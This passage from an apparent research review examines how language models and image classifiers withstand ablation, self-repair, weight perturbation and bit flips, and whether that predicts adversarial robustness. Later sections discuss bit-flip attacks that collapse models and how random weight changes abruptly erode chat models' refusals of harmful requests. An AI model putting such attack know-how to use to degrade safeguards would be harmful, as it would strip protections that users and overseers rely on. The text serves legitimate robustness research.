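Damage does not build up steadily as critical neurons disappear. In a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the probability of "Paris" as France's capital was 74% with one critical neuron zeroed and 46% with two. With all three gone, it fell to 0.0005%. Qin and colleagues examined this effect more closely in two small Llama models, each with four critical neurons, by zeroing every possible subset:

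| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The four neurons look more like backups for one another, since any one of them can keep the model working, though less well. Qin and colleagues instead interpret the result as a tightly coupled circuit that fails when the whole set is gone, but a circuit that needed every neuron would fail as soon as one was removed.

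This is a serious problem for resilience tests that ablate one part at a time. All four neurons would appear unimportant in such a test, and even in a test of every pair, although removing all four does more damage than removing a thousand high-ranked neurons elsewhere in the same models.

The search found the same critical neurons regardless of the starting text. For the DeepSeek model, 16 passages in five languages all led to the same three. The critical neurons also stayed the same after fine-tuning. Zeroing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B also broke two earlier Llama models of that size, and the three in Qwen2.5-72B were critical both before and after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning usually includes training to refuse harmful requests, so two versions of a model can share the same critical neurons but respond very differently to such requests. The number of critical neurons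 is therefore unlikely to explain why one version is easier to jailbreak than another.

### Missing information or a missing constant?

The critical neurons may be important because they help produce massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), one or two early blocks add these values to the stream, and late blocks cancel them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes the early step in models such as Llama-2, where a few "super neurons" with unusually large weights amplify the signal of a text's first token. A role in massive activations would explain why the critical neurons cluster in the outer layers and why the same neurons are critical whatever the text. Qin and colleagues suggest a connection with attention sinks, the tendency of many attention heads to focus on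 the first token, but leave it for future work.

If the connection is real, zero ablation may be misleading. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes massive activations as acting like constants that do not depend on the input, although zeroing even the largest few makes a model collapse. Replacing a constant with its mean would change almost nothing. The collapse would then be what Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than a loss of information about the text.

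Qin and colleagues' scaling experiment fits this explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the critical neurons' activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Reversing their sign raised it to 26, and zeroing them raised it to 3.85 million. Later layers seem to depend on a large value there, and one with the wrong sign does much less damage than zero. Repeating the search with mean ablation would test the explanation directly.

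### Hubs of correlated activity

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a graph from the neurons' activity, because counting links cannot single out hubs within a layer. They recorded the hidden state at one layer while a model read a text, and treated each number in it as a neuron. The link between two neurons is the correlation between their activations across tokens, and a hub is a neuron with strong links to many others.

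In two small Qwen models, nearly 40 of the 50 strongest hubs were hubs for every text. Zheng and colleagues then zeroed 1% of the neurons in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the hubs did the most damage in every model:

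| Model size (billions of weights) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost after removing hubs | 45.4% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 66.6% | 69.8% |

The larger models show bigger losses in this table, probably because they started with higher accuracy rather than because they are more fragile. The losses are almost certainly relative to each model's starting accuracy, since the intact models score roughly 47% to 80% on MMLU. If so, all five models fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

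Removing highly connected neurons (hubs) did more damage than removing the most active ones, so a neuron's importance depends on more than the size of its signal. Removing the least connected neurons did much less damage. The model with 1.5 billion weights lost 11.7% of its accuracy when a quarter of the neurons in one middle layer were removed.

The graph can also be used to predict how well a model handles a particular text. In three small models, a predictor given the graph explained about 90% of the variation in perplexity between texts, compared with about 40% for one given the activations. The comparison favours the graph because it gives the predictor far more data. For the smallest Pythia model, the graph provides about 590,000 numbers per text, while the activations provide 768. Zheng and colleagues also used graphs to distinguish true answers from false ones, but did not test them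 on jailbreaks.

### Does damage stay local?

If each skill depended on its own group of components, damage to one group would leave other skills intact. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for such groups in three Llama-based models. For each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, they pruned each model to see which weight matrices ("modules") it relied on. They had ChatGPT label the skills the questions required, linked modules that supported the same skills, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities.

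Each community had its own mixture of skills, but the mixtures did not match categories such as memory or language. Many modules also had links to other communities. Fine-tuning only the community associated with a skill changed the weights most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random modules. Fine-tuning all modules worked best.

These results are only indirect evidence that damage would spread across skills. A fine-tuning test shows where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where the model would lose it. Removing one community at a time and comparing the losses across skills would show whether damage spreads. The evidence is clearer for the critical neurons, since removing them destroyed every ability that Qin and colleagues tested.

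### How far the comparison with hub networks goes

Like the internet, a language model usually withstands random removal because it seldom hits the parts that matter. When it does, the damage can be severe. Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random neurons in one MLP step of Llama-3.2-1B and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity rose from 18 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191. A standard deviation that much larger than the average means that a few of the draws accounted for most of the increase.

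The comparison is weaker for how the network fails. Removing the internet's hubs disconnects it, whereas removing a few critical neurons from a language model leaves nearly every route open, as does removing the strongest links from Sulyok and colleagues' networks. Zheng and colleagues' hubs also differ from internet hubs because their links are correlations. Two neurons can be strongly correlated without either affecting the other, if both respond to the same earlier signal.

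Within a single model, depth, sensitivity to noise and correlated activity each help researchers find parts whose removal does far more harm than random removal. However, a model's tolerance of random removal poorly predicts its tolerance of targeted removal, and its size does not predict how many critical neurons it has.

These ablations do not directly test adversarial robustness. Qin and colleagues disturbed the model's input with random noise rather than adversarial prompts, and only to rank neurons. Someone who can only write prompts cannot set a neuron to zero, though an attacker who can flip bits in the stored weights might come close. A jailbreak also needs a model that still writes fluently, because someone seeking harmful instructions cannot use a row of backslashes. Parts that support refusal and little else, such as safety heads, are more relevant because a model could lose them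 and still answer.

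## Does self-repair make a model look sturdier than it is?

Self-repair can make a model look sturdier than it is. When an experimenter ablates an attention head, later components often change their output in ways that offset part of the loss, so the head seems to matter less than it does. Some of this self-repair comes from other heads taking over the ablated head's work. The rest comes largely from components that were working against the ablated head and now do so less, or from the rescaling of the model's activations before the output. No one has shown that any of this helps against adversarial inputs. In the circuit where researchers first found backup heads, adding one sentence to the prompt does far more damage than removing the main heads.

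### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured performance in logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. On average, the right name scored about 3.55 logits higher than the wrong one, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable.

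The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail without the name movers, but when they ablated all three, the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had started writing the correct name to the output. The eight with the largest effect became known as backup name movers.

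The backups were already active before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups exist because of dropout during training.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a larger language model, which had seven billion weights and was trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked token without passing through other components.

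In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the preferred token's logit, now lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to separate the two kinds of response. Let u be the input, let x be a component that normally equals u, and let the output be

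y = x + f(x, u),

where f is a later component. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both of these cases:

- Erasure: f = −x. The output is always 0, because the later component cancels whatever x contributes.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is always u, because the later component supplies the value when x does not.

An ablation test shows no damage in either case, but only the self-repairing network had a useful output to preserve. Real models combine the two, in proportions that change with depth. Compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely after ablations at layer 23 of 32, where nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less.

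Self-repair is puzzling because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

### How much of the loss is repaired?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not show up in the final logit:

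self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits to the correct token, and ablating it lowers the final logit by 0.8. Self-repair is then 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 logits, or 60% of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training text. They also tested other Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. If self-repair averaged 60%, we therefore couldn't reliably use that average to predict how much would occur on the next prompt.

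Part of the repair involves no substitute at all. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. If ablating a head shrinks the stream, the new divisor S′ is smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia, where only LayerNorm can respond, the change in the correct token's logit is

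(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 2.0 and S/S′ is 1.05, the logit changes by 0.5 − 2.1 = −1.6. It falls by 1.6 instead of 2.0, although no other component has done anything different.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat the figure as rough because they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. LayerNorm's compensation also depends on the form of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, S/S′, the ratio of LayerNorm's scaling factor before ablation to its value after, was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. In another last-layer head, zero ablation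 often raised the correct token's logit, which a resilience test based on zero ablation could record as sturdiness.

### Released suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-studied example of erasure in GPT-2 Small, a head whose main role is to lower the logit of a word when earlier components favour repeating it. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components favour "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. If an experimenter ablates the components that favoured "love", the head has nothing to suppress, so the logit recovers some of what it lost from the ablation.

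In the name-copying task, the same suppression works against the right answer, since that name also appears earlier in the sentence. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and added up how much each later head's contribution changed. This head and one other suppressor accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads work differently. They normally attend less to the name because of the name movers' output, so without that output they attend more and copy the name themselves.

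Single neurons can also release suppression. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differ between prompts, which may be one reason repair varies so much.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how the balance between sources of self-repair changes with model size. They split the response to an ablation into released suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the change in LayerNorm. When they ablated ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, these sources together restored 0.97 logits, with 0.51 coming from other heads and MLP layers and 0.32 from released suppression.

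They then compared six Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads had lost 0.5 logits of direct effect. The model with 410 million weights restored about 0.55 logits, so its output ended up slightly better than before ablation. The model with 12 billion weights was still down about 0.38 logits. One reason is that its suppressor heads normally took away only 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model, so it had less suppression to release. The result covers a single skill, but it suggests that ablation resilience measured in a small model may not hold for a larger one in the same family.

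Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already there. They asked four chat models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from normal (1) through absent (0) to reversed (−1). A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would produce a jump. They found a straight line instead:

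contribution of a later component = own + γλ,

where own and γ are constants for that component. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later components they tested, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that every case is released opposition. A backup head that contributes nothing at full signal, and steadily more as the signal fades, would also have a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share with negative slopes may not be typical. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line.

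### Layers that correct each other

Components often oppose one another even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The similarity between two random vectors with 4,096 numbers each would almost never fall below −0.05. Layers further apart did not oppose one another in this way.

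In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's output up and down before it reached the next layer. Doubling it strengthened the next layer's opposing output, and the relation was roughly linear. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing output, as self-repair would, though they caution that such an extreme change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

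These corrections cannot fully explain self-repair, because the GPT-2 models have backup heads but not this pattern. But they show how an ablation can mislead. If layer 10 normally cancels part of what layer 9 writes, removing layer 9 also removes the need for that correction, so the damage looks smaller than layer 9's output would suggest. Patrawala and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs.

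### Recovery from corrupted inputs

The studies so far look at how models compensate for a missing part of the network. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) examines how models recover from damaged input, which is closer to what an adversary causes. However, the damage in its experiments is random, rather than chosen by an attacker to do the most harm.

In their first experiment, Garg and Beck trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences. At test time, they replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers, for example with zeros, but always left the last number intact. They then checked whether the model still predicted the right next number.

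They also combined this with ablation, which makes the study one of the few to disturb a model's parts and its inputs at the same time. They made some or all of the eight heads in one layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding text, so that the heads could no longer select what to read. The table gives accuracy for the larger model, averaged over which of its ten layers they ablated:

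| Numbers replaced with zeros | No heads ablated | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Corrupting the input did great damage, while ablating any one layer's heads added almost none. An average over ten layers could hide a layer that matters somewhat, but not one the model cannot do without, because ablating that layer would by itself pull the top row down to 90% or less. The same network is therefore very resilient to losing one layer's heads but fragile when its input is corrupted. With only two such networks, the experiment cannot show whether models that are more resilient to ablation also recover better from corruption.

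Garg and Beck also tested five chat models with 1 to 32 billion weights on science questions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension. They deleted words, replaced them with words like "the" and "of", scrambled letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least.

To see where recovery happens, they copied activations from a run on the intact input into a run on the corrupted one. In the early layers, this had the largest effect at the corrupted positions. In later layers, the effect was larger at intact positions, and finally at the position where the model makes its prediction. So a model that recovers seems to gather enough information from the intact text to outweigh the damage.

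Not all of this is repair in a strong sense. Number sequences are highly redundant, so the remaining numbers may be enough to reveal the rule. Garg and Beck never corrupted the answer options or the answer in the passage, and they acknowledge that chat models may draw on prior knowledge. The small transformers were also trained with dropout, which gave them some exposure to missing information inside the network, though not in the input.

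Training on damaged inputs helped much more than any self-repair that arises without it. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers set to zero, the larger of the small models kept 50% accuracy with up to 90% of the numbers corrupted, compared with up to 40% before. Its accuracy on intact sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. The gains for Llama-3-8B were less consistent and depended on the task.

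Good recovery from random corruption is still weak evidence of adversarial robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier trained on random noise was almost as easy to fool as one trained without it. Garg and Beck also found that on inputs from which a model recovered, its output responded almost linearly to the corruption, and that the further training made the response more linear. Goodfellow and colleagues blame nearly linear behaviour for models' vulnerability to adversarial inputs. The two findings are compatible, because a linear response need not be steep, but near-linearity does not by itself stop an attacker.

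### Three explanations for a small loss

A model may lose little performance after an ablation because it has spare copies of the ablated part, because other parts compensate, or because the ablation puts it in an unnatural internal state. Logits can help distinguish these explanations when accuracy can't.

If the model has spare copies, other components were already contributing the same information. Ablating a head lowers the correct token's logit by the head's full direct effect, but the remaining components still contribute enough to produce the right answer, as in a linear model that adds up a thousand weak features. If later components compensate, their outputs change after the ablation and the logit falls by less than the direct effect. If the ablation has created an unnatural state, the apparent repair should depend heavily on the replacement value, and it may shrink when the experimenter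 holds LayerNorm's divisor fixed. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, and they suspect that many apparent cases of self-repair are side effects of unnatural states.

Self-repair is not always easy to distinguish from redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, had little effect in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. The paper calls this compensation, but having many similar heads could produce the same result. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that induction heads do not show self-repair.

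### Would compensation help against an adversary?

McGrath and colleagues' toy model shows why perfect self-repair need not protect a model from adversarial inputs. If an experimenter sets x to zero, the later component supplies u and the output is correct. If an attacker changes the input from u to some other value, x takes on that value too. The later component stays off because nothing is missing, and the model outputs the attacker's value.

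Released suppression can even make an attack easier. Take the head from the worked example, which contributes 2.0 logits to the correct answer, and let other evidence contribute 0.4. Compare a network without suppression to one in which a later component cancels 60% of whatever the head contributes:

| | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct answer | 2.4 | 1.2 |
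| Loss when the head is ablated | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Shift in the head's output that removes the lead | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Shift in the other evidence that removes the lead | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The network with suppression loses less when an experimenter ablates the head, and withstands a larger shift in the head's output. But an attacker who can optimise against the whole model will target the other evidence, where half the shift is now enough. This arithmetic is for a simple linear case, and real suppressors may have benefits that it leaves out. For instance, McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression improves GPT-2 Small's predictions overall.

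Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they used their knowledge of the circuit with the backup heads to design misleading prompts. The circuit picks the name that appears only once, so they added a sentence that repeats the right name, such as one about Mary having a good day. As a control, they added a sentence that repeats the wrong name.

| Disturbance | Lead of the right name (logits) | How often the wrong name scores higher |
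|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence with the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence with the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The misleading sentence cut the lead by 65%, compared with 5% for ablating all three name movers. The control shows that the extra length did not cause the drop. The backups do not prevent it, plausibly because they rely on the same information about which name is repeated, and the new sentence makes that information useless. But Wang and colleagues did not trace what the backups do on these prompts, and they say they do not fully understand why the prompts work. They also wrote the prompts by hand, so an automated search might find ones that cut the lead further.

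This evidence comes from one skill in one small model, and it shows only that strong self-repair and a serious weakness to altered inputs can coexist. Whether self-repair makes attacks harder or easier overall remains untested. Gupta and colleagues' method, holding the responding heads at their normal output and measuring how the result changes, could test this. Running an optimised attack on the same model, once with those heads free to respond and once with them held fixed, would show how much their response helps.

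## Does a model that tolerates changed weights tolerate adversarial inputs?

A model that tolerates changed weights does not necessarily tolerate adversarial inputs, and training an image classifier to resist adversarial inputs can make it more sensitive to changed weights. The two kinds of tolerance are correlated among adversarially trained networks, but that result comes from measuring how changed weights affect performance on adversarial images. Researchers have studied how adversarial robustness relates to weight perturbations more often than how it relates to ablation, so this work is the closest substitute for the missing ablation studies.

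### Shifting the weights or shifting the inputs

In a linear model, an attacker who can shift every input by up to ε can change the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. One who can shift every weight by up to ε can instead change it by

ε(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

Larger weights therefore make a model easier to attack through its inputs, but its sensitivity to weight changes grows with the size of the inputs. In the earlier linear example, flipping the prediction of any of the three models requires shifting every weight by more than 1, yet the model with weak features can be flipped by an input shift a hundred times smaller than the other two require.

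In a deep network, changes to weights and changes to inputs are harder to separate, because earlier weights produce the inputs to later layers. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derived limits on how far each kind of change can move the margin between two classes. Both limits grow with the size of the weights in the layers the change passes through, so smaller weights should help against both.

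However, their experiment found that training a network to tolerate one kind of change gave it little or no extra tolerance of the other. They trained small networks with four layers (128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons) to classify handwritten digits. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training with shifts of up to 0.09 per pixel, and one had a penalty for sensitivity to weight shifts of 0.01. They then ran 100 steps of PGD on the weights and pixels together, with many combinations of limits on the two. The adversarially trained network tolerated weight changes less well than the ordinary one. The network trained for weight tolerance resisted input attacks only slightly better than the ordinary one. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the penalty used to train it also included a term for pixel shifts of 0.01.

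The paper tests one small architecture on an easy task and shows the accuracies only as contour plots, so it establishes that tolerance to changed weights and tolerance to adversarial inputs can diverge, but not how much they usually do. Duddu and colleagues' finding that adversarial training lowered fault tolerance also supports this. A network can still learn both kinds of tolerance. When Tsai and colleagues added a penalty for weight sensitivity to adversarial training, the area under the accuracy curve rose by about 24%.

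In a companion paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai, Hsu and colleagues trained the same kind of network for weight tolerance alone. This roughly doubled the area under the accuracy curve for worst-case weight changes and reduced the accuracy lost to 2-bit storage by two-thirds. They did not test the networks on adversarial inputs.

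*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) gives a more encouraging result. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs only the weights during training, improved adversarial robustness by itself. However, the test limited input changes to a Euclidean length of 32/255, a quarter of the usual limit in the adversarial training studies below.

### Weight changes during adversarial training

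Adversarial training is prone to overfitting. After 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, a standard network had a robust accuracy of 84% on those images but 43% on new ones. The difference is called the robust generalisation gap. For ordinary accuracy, the gap is normally under ten points.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, linked this gap to how the network responds to changed weights. They moved the weights in a random direction and measured how quickly the adversarial loss, the loss on adversarial images, rose. A slow rise means the loss landscape is flat. As training went on, the landscape became sharper and the gap widened. Among five training methods, those with flatter landscapes had smaller gaps.

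Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), flattens the landscape directly. At each training step it looks for the small weight change v that raises the adversarial loss ρ the most, works out the update at the changed weights, and then takes v away again. In symbols, it minimises

max ρ(w + v), where ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ in every layer.

AWP narrowed the gap and raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.79% to 55.39%. It also raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks, by 0.5 to 3.1 points across five training methods. It worked well only when γ was between about 0.1% and 0.5%. At 2%, the landscape was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell because the network no longer learned the training images well enough. Random weight changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the landscape as much as AWP did at 0.5%,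 and at that size they lowered robust accuracy.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, varied the size of the AWP perturbation from zero to eight times a base value and found the same pattern. Small perturbations helped somewhat and large ones did considerable harm. Their own variant perturbs the weights only on images that the network already handles fairly well, with a loss below 1.7. These are their CIFAR-10 results under PGD:

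| Training | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.32% | 45.08% |
| With AWP | 55.54% | 54.64% |
| With Yu and colleagues' variant | 58.55% | 58.01% |

AWP beats the ordinary run by 9.6 points at the end of training, but by only 3.2 points when each run is measured at its best. About two thirds of its final advantage is therefore robustness that the ordinary run reached and then lost, and that early stopping could have preserved. The variant's lead over AWP also depends on the attack. In a larger network, it was 4.3 points under PGD but 0.8 under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

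Yu and colleagues conclude that tolerance of weight changes and adversarial robustness are "not mutually beneficial". They suggest that a network has limited capacity, so it gives up some resistance to one disturbance to cope with the other. Their evidence is robust accuracy at different training settings, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because large perturbations might simply make training harder.

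### A correlation among finished networks

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) come closest to testing whether tolerance to weight changes can rank trained networks by adversarial robustness. They trained many versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all with some form of adversarial training. For each one, they made ten random weight changes of up to half the size of each layer's weights, generated new adversarial examples against the changed network, and measured how much the adversarial loss rose. This rise correlated at 0.85 with the adversarial loss of the unchanged network. For worst-case weight changes, which had to be far smaller (up to 0.075%), the correlation was 0.54.

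The first correlation is strong, but much of it seems to reflect overfitting. The paper sorts 19 training methods into three groups by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training:

| Group | Robust accuracy at the end | Rise in adversarial loss after random weight changes | Robust accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 45.7% | 0.40 | 46.4% |
| Average | 41.3% | 0.69 | 44.0% |
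| Poor | 39.0% | 1.21 | 45.6% |

With early stopping, the poor group becomes almost as robust as the good group and more robust than the average one. Stutz and colleagues also found that early stopping gives flatter networks. So sensitivity to changed weights is a good sign that a network has overfitted, but it may be a much weaker sign of how robust the training method can make a network at its best. It also doesn't rank individual methods exactly. The flattest network under random weight changes had a robust accuracy of 41.4%, lower than several sharper ones.

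This correlation does not contradict Tsai and colleagues, because they compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, while Stutz and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with each other. Adversarial training could make networks more sensitive to weight changes, even if the more robust of the adversarially trained networks are less sensitive than the rest. The AWP results are consistent with both findings, because they concern the effect of adding a certain amount of weight perturbation during training. The benefit of this method within a narrow range does not imply that, among finished networks, the one that best tolerates changed weights is the best choice.

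The choice of images matters even more for ablation. Resilience tests normally use ordinary inputs, and Stutz and colleagues state that flatness of the loss on such inputs cannot be expected to correlate with adversarial robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies networks that keep doing well on the attack used in training but suddenly lose their robustness to PGD. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% between a running average of such a network's weights and its current weights, while robustness to PGD fell by 69–77%. Anyone who checked only the training loss would have concluded that the network tolerated the change in weights.

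Measured flatness also depends partly on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output the same. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled their baseline network, a standard measure of sharpness changed from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the rescaling, with no effect on robustness. Their own measure avoids this problem by scaling weight changes relative to each layer. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a related problem in a more recent measure, which can grow without limit while the model's predictions stay the same. A robustness guarantee based on that measure underestimated one increase in loss by a factor of more than 210.

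### How much damage one bit can do

Most of the studies so far limit how far the weights can move. A hardware fault can move a single weight much further. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, studied the effect of flipping a single stored bit in 19 image classifiers. They measured the relative accuracy drop,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

and counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits causes a drop of more than 10%. By that definition, 40–50% of the parameters in most of the networks were vulnerable. In one network, whose activation function allows negative outputs, the share was 99%. Most of the networks had at least one parameter where a single flip cost over 90% of the accuracy. The researchers tested every bit in the eight digit classifiers and estimated the shares for the larger networks.

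Hong and colleagues contrast this with an earlier CIFAR-10 study, in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. The errors in that study were probably milder. If half of the parameters each have one dangerous bit out of 32, one random flip in 64 is dangerous, or about 40 of the 2,600.

One flip does so much damage because it can turn a weight of 0.156 into about 5 × 10³⁷, while removing the same weight would only set it to zero. Dropout, which prepares a network only for missing neurons, gave little protection. On handwritten digits, the vulnerable share was 49% with dropout and 50% without it. On CIFAR-10, it was 41% with dropout and 47% without. The share also varies too little between architectures to explain much about why some are easier to fool than others.

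Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, limits how far a bit flip can move them. It reduced the vulnerable share on handwritten digits to 1–2%. But quantised models usually keep a few parameters at high precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the danger is concentrated in those parameters. In a ResNet18, a random flip in the quantised weights lowered accuracy by a median of 0 percentage points, compared with 75 for a flip in the high-precision parameters. For each of the ten models tested, including four language models, a median of at most 24 flips was enough to reduce the model to random guessing in most runs.

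Random damage to language models is likewise mostly harmless and occasionally disastrous. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials of random bit flips in a quantised OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials but exceeded 100 in 26, and the researchers traced the collapse to single bits in the cases they examined. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) also reports catastrophic failures from one flipped bit in Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models.

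Related models can share these weak points. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that bit flips chosen for their effect on a language model also reduced the accuracy of image-and-text models built on it by at least half. Like Qin and colleagues' critical neurons, these shared weak points are unlikely to explain why some related models resist adversarial inputs better than others.

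### Refusals under random weight changes

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested refusal, which matters more for jailbreaks. They changed the weights of four chat models in random directions and checked whether the models still refused 80 harmful requests. Refusal rates barely changed until the weights had moved a certain distance, then fell almost abruptly, while the models could still write fluently. Performance on exam questions declined gradually from the start. The same weight change can therefore lower general ability while leaving refusals intact, so a resilience score based on one need not hold for the other.

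Peng and colleagues turned this into a score out of 100, the average share of requests that a model refuses over random changes of up to half the size of its weights. They also put 520 harmful requests to the unchanged models:

| Model | Score under random weight changes | Requests not refused, unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.4 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 82.0 | 6 |
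| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 13 |

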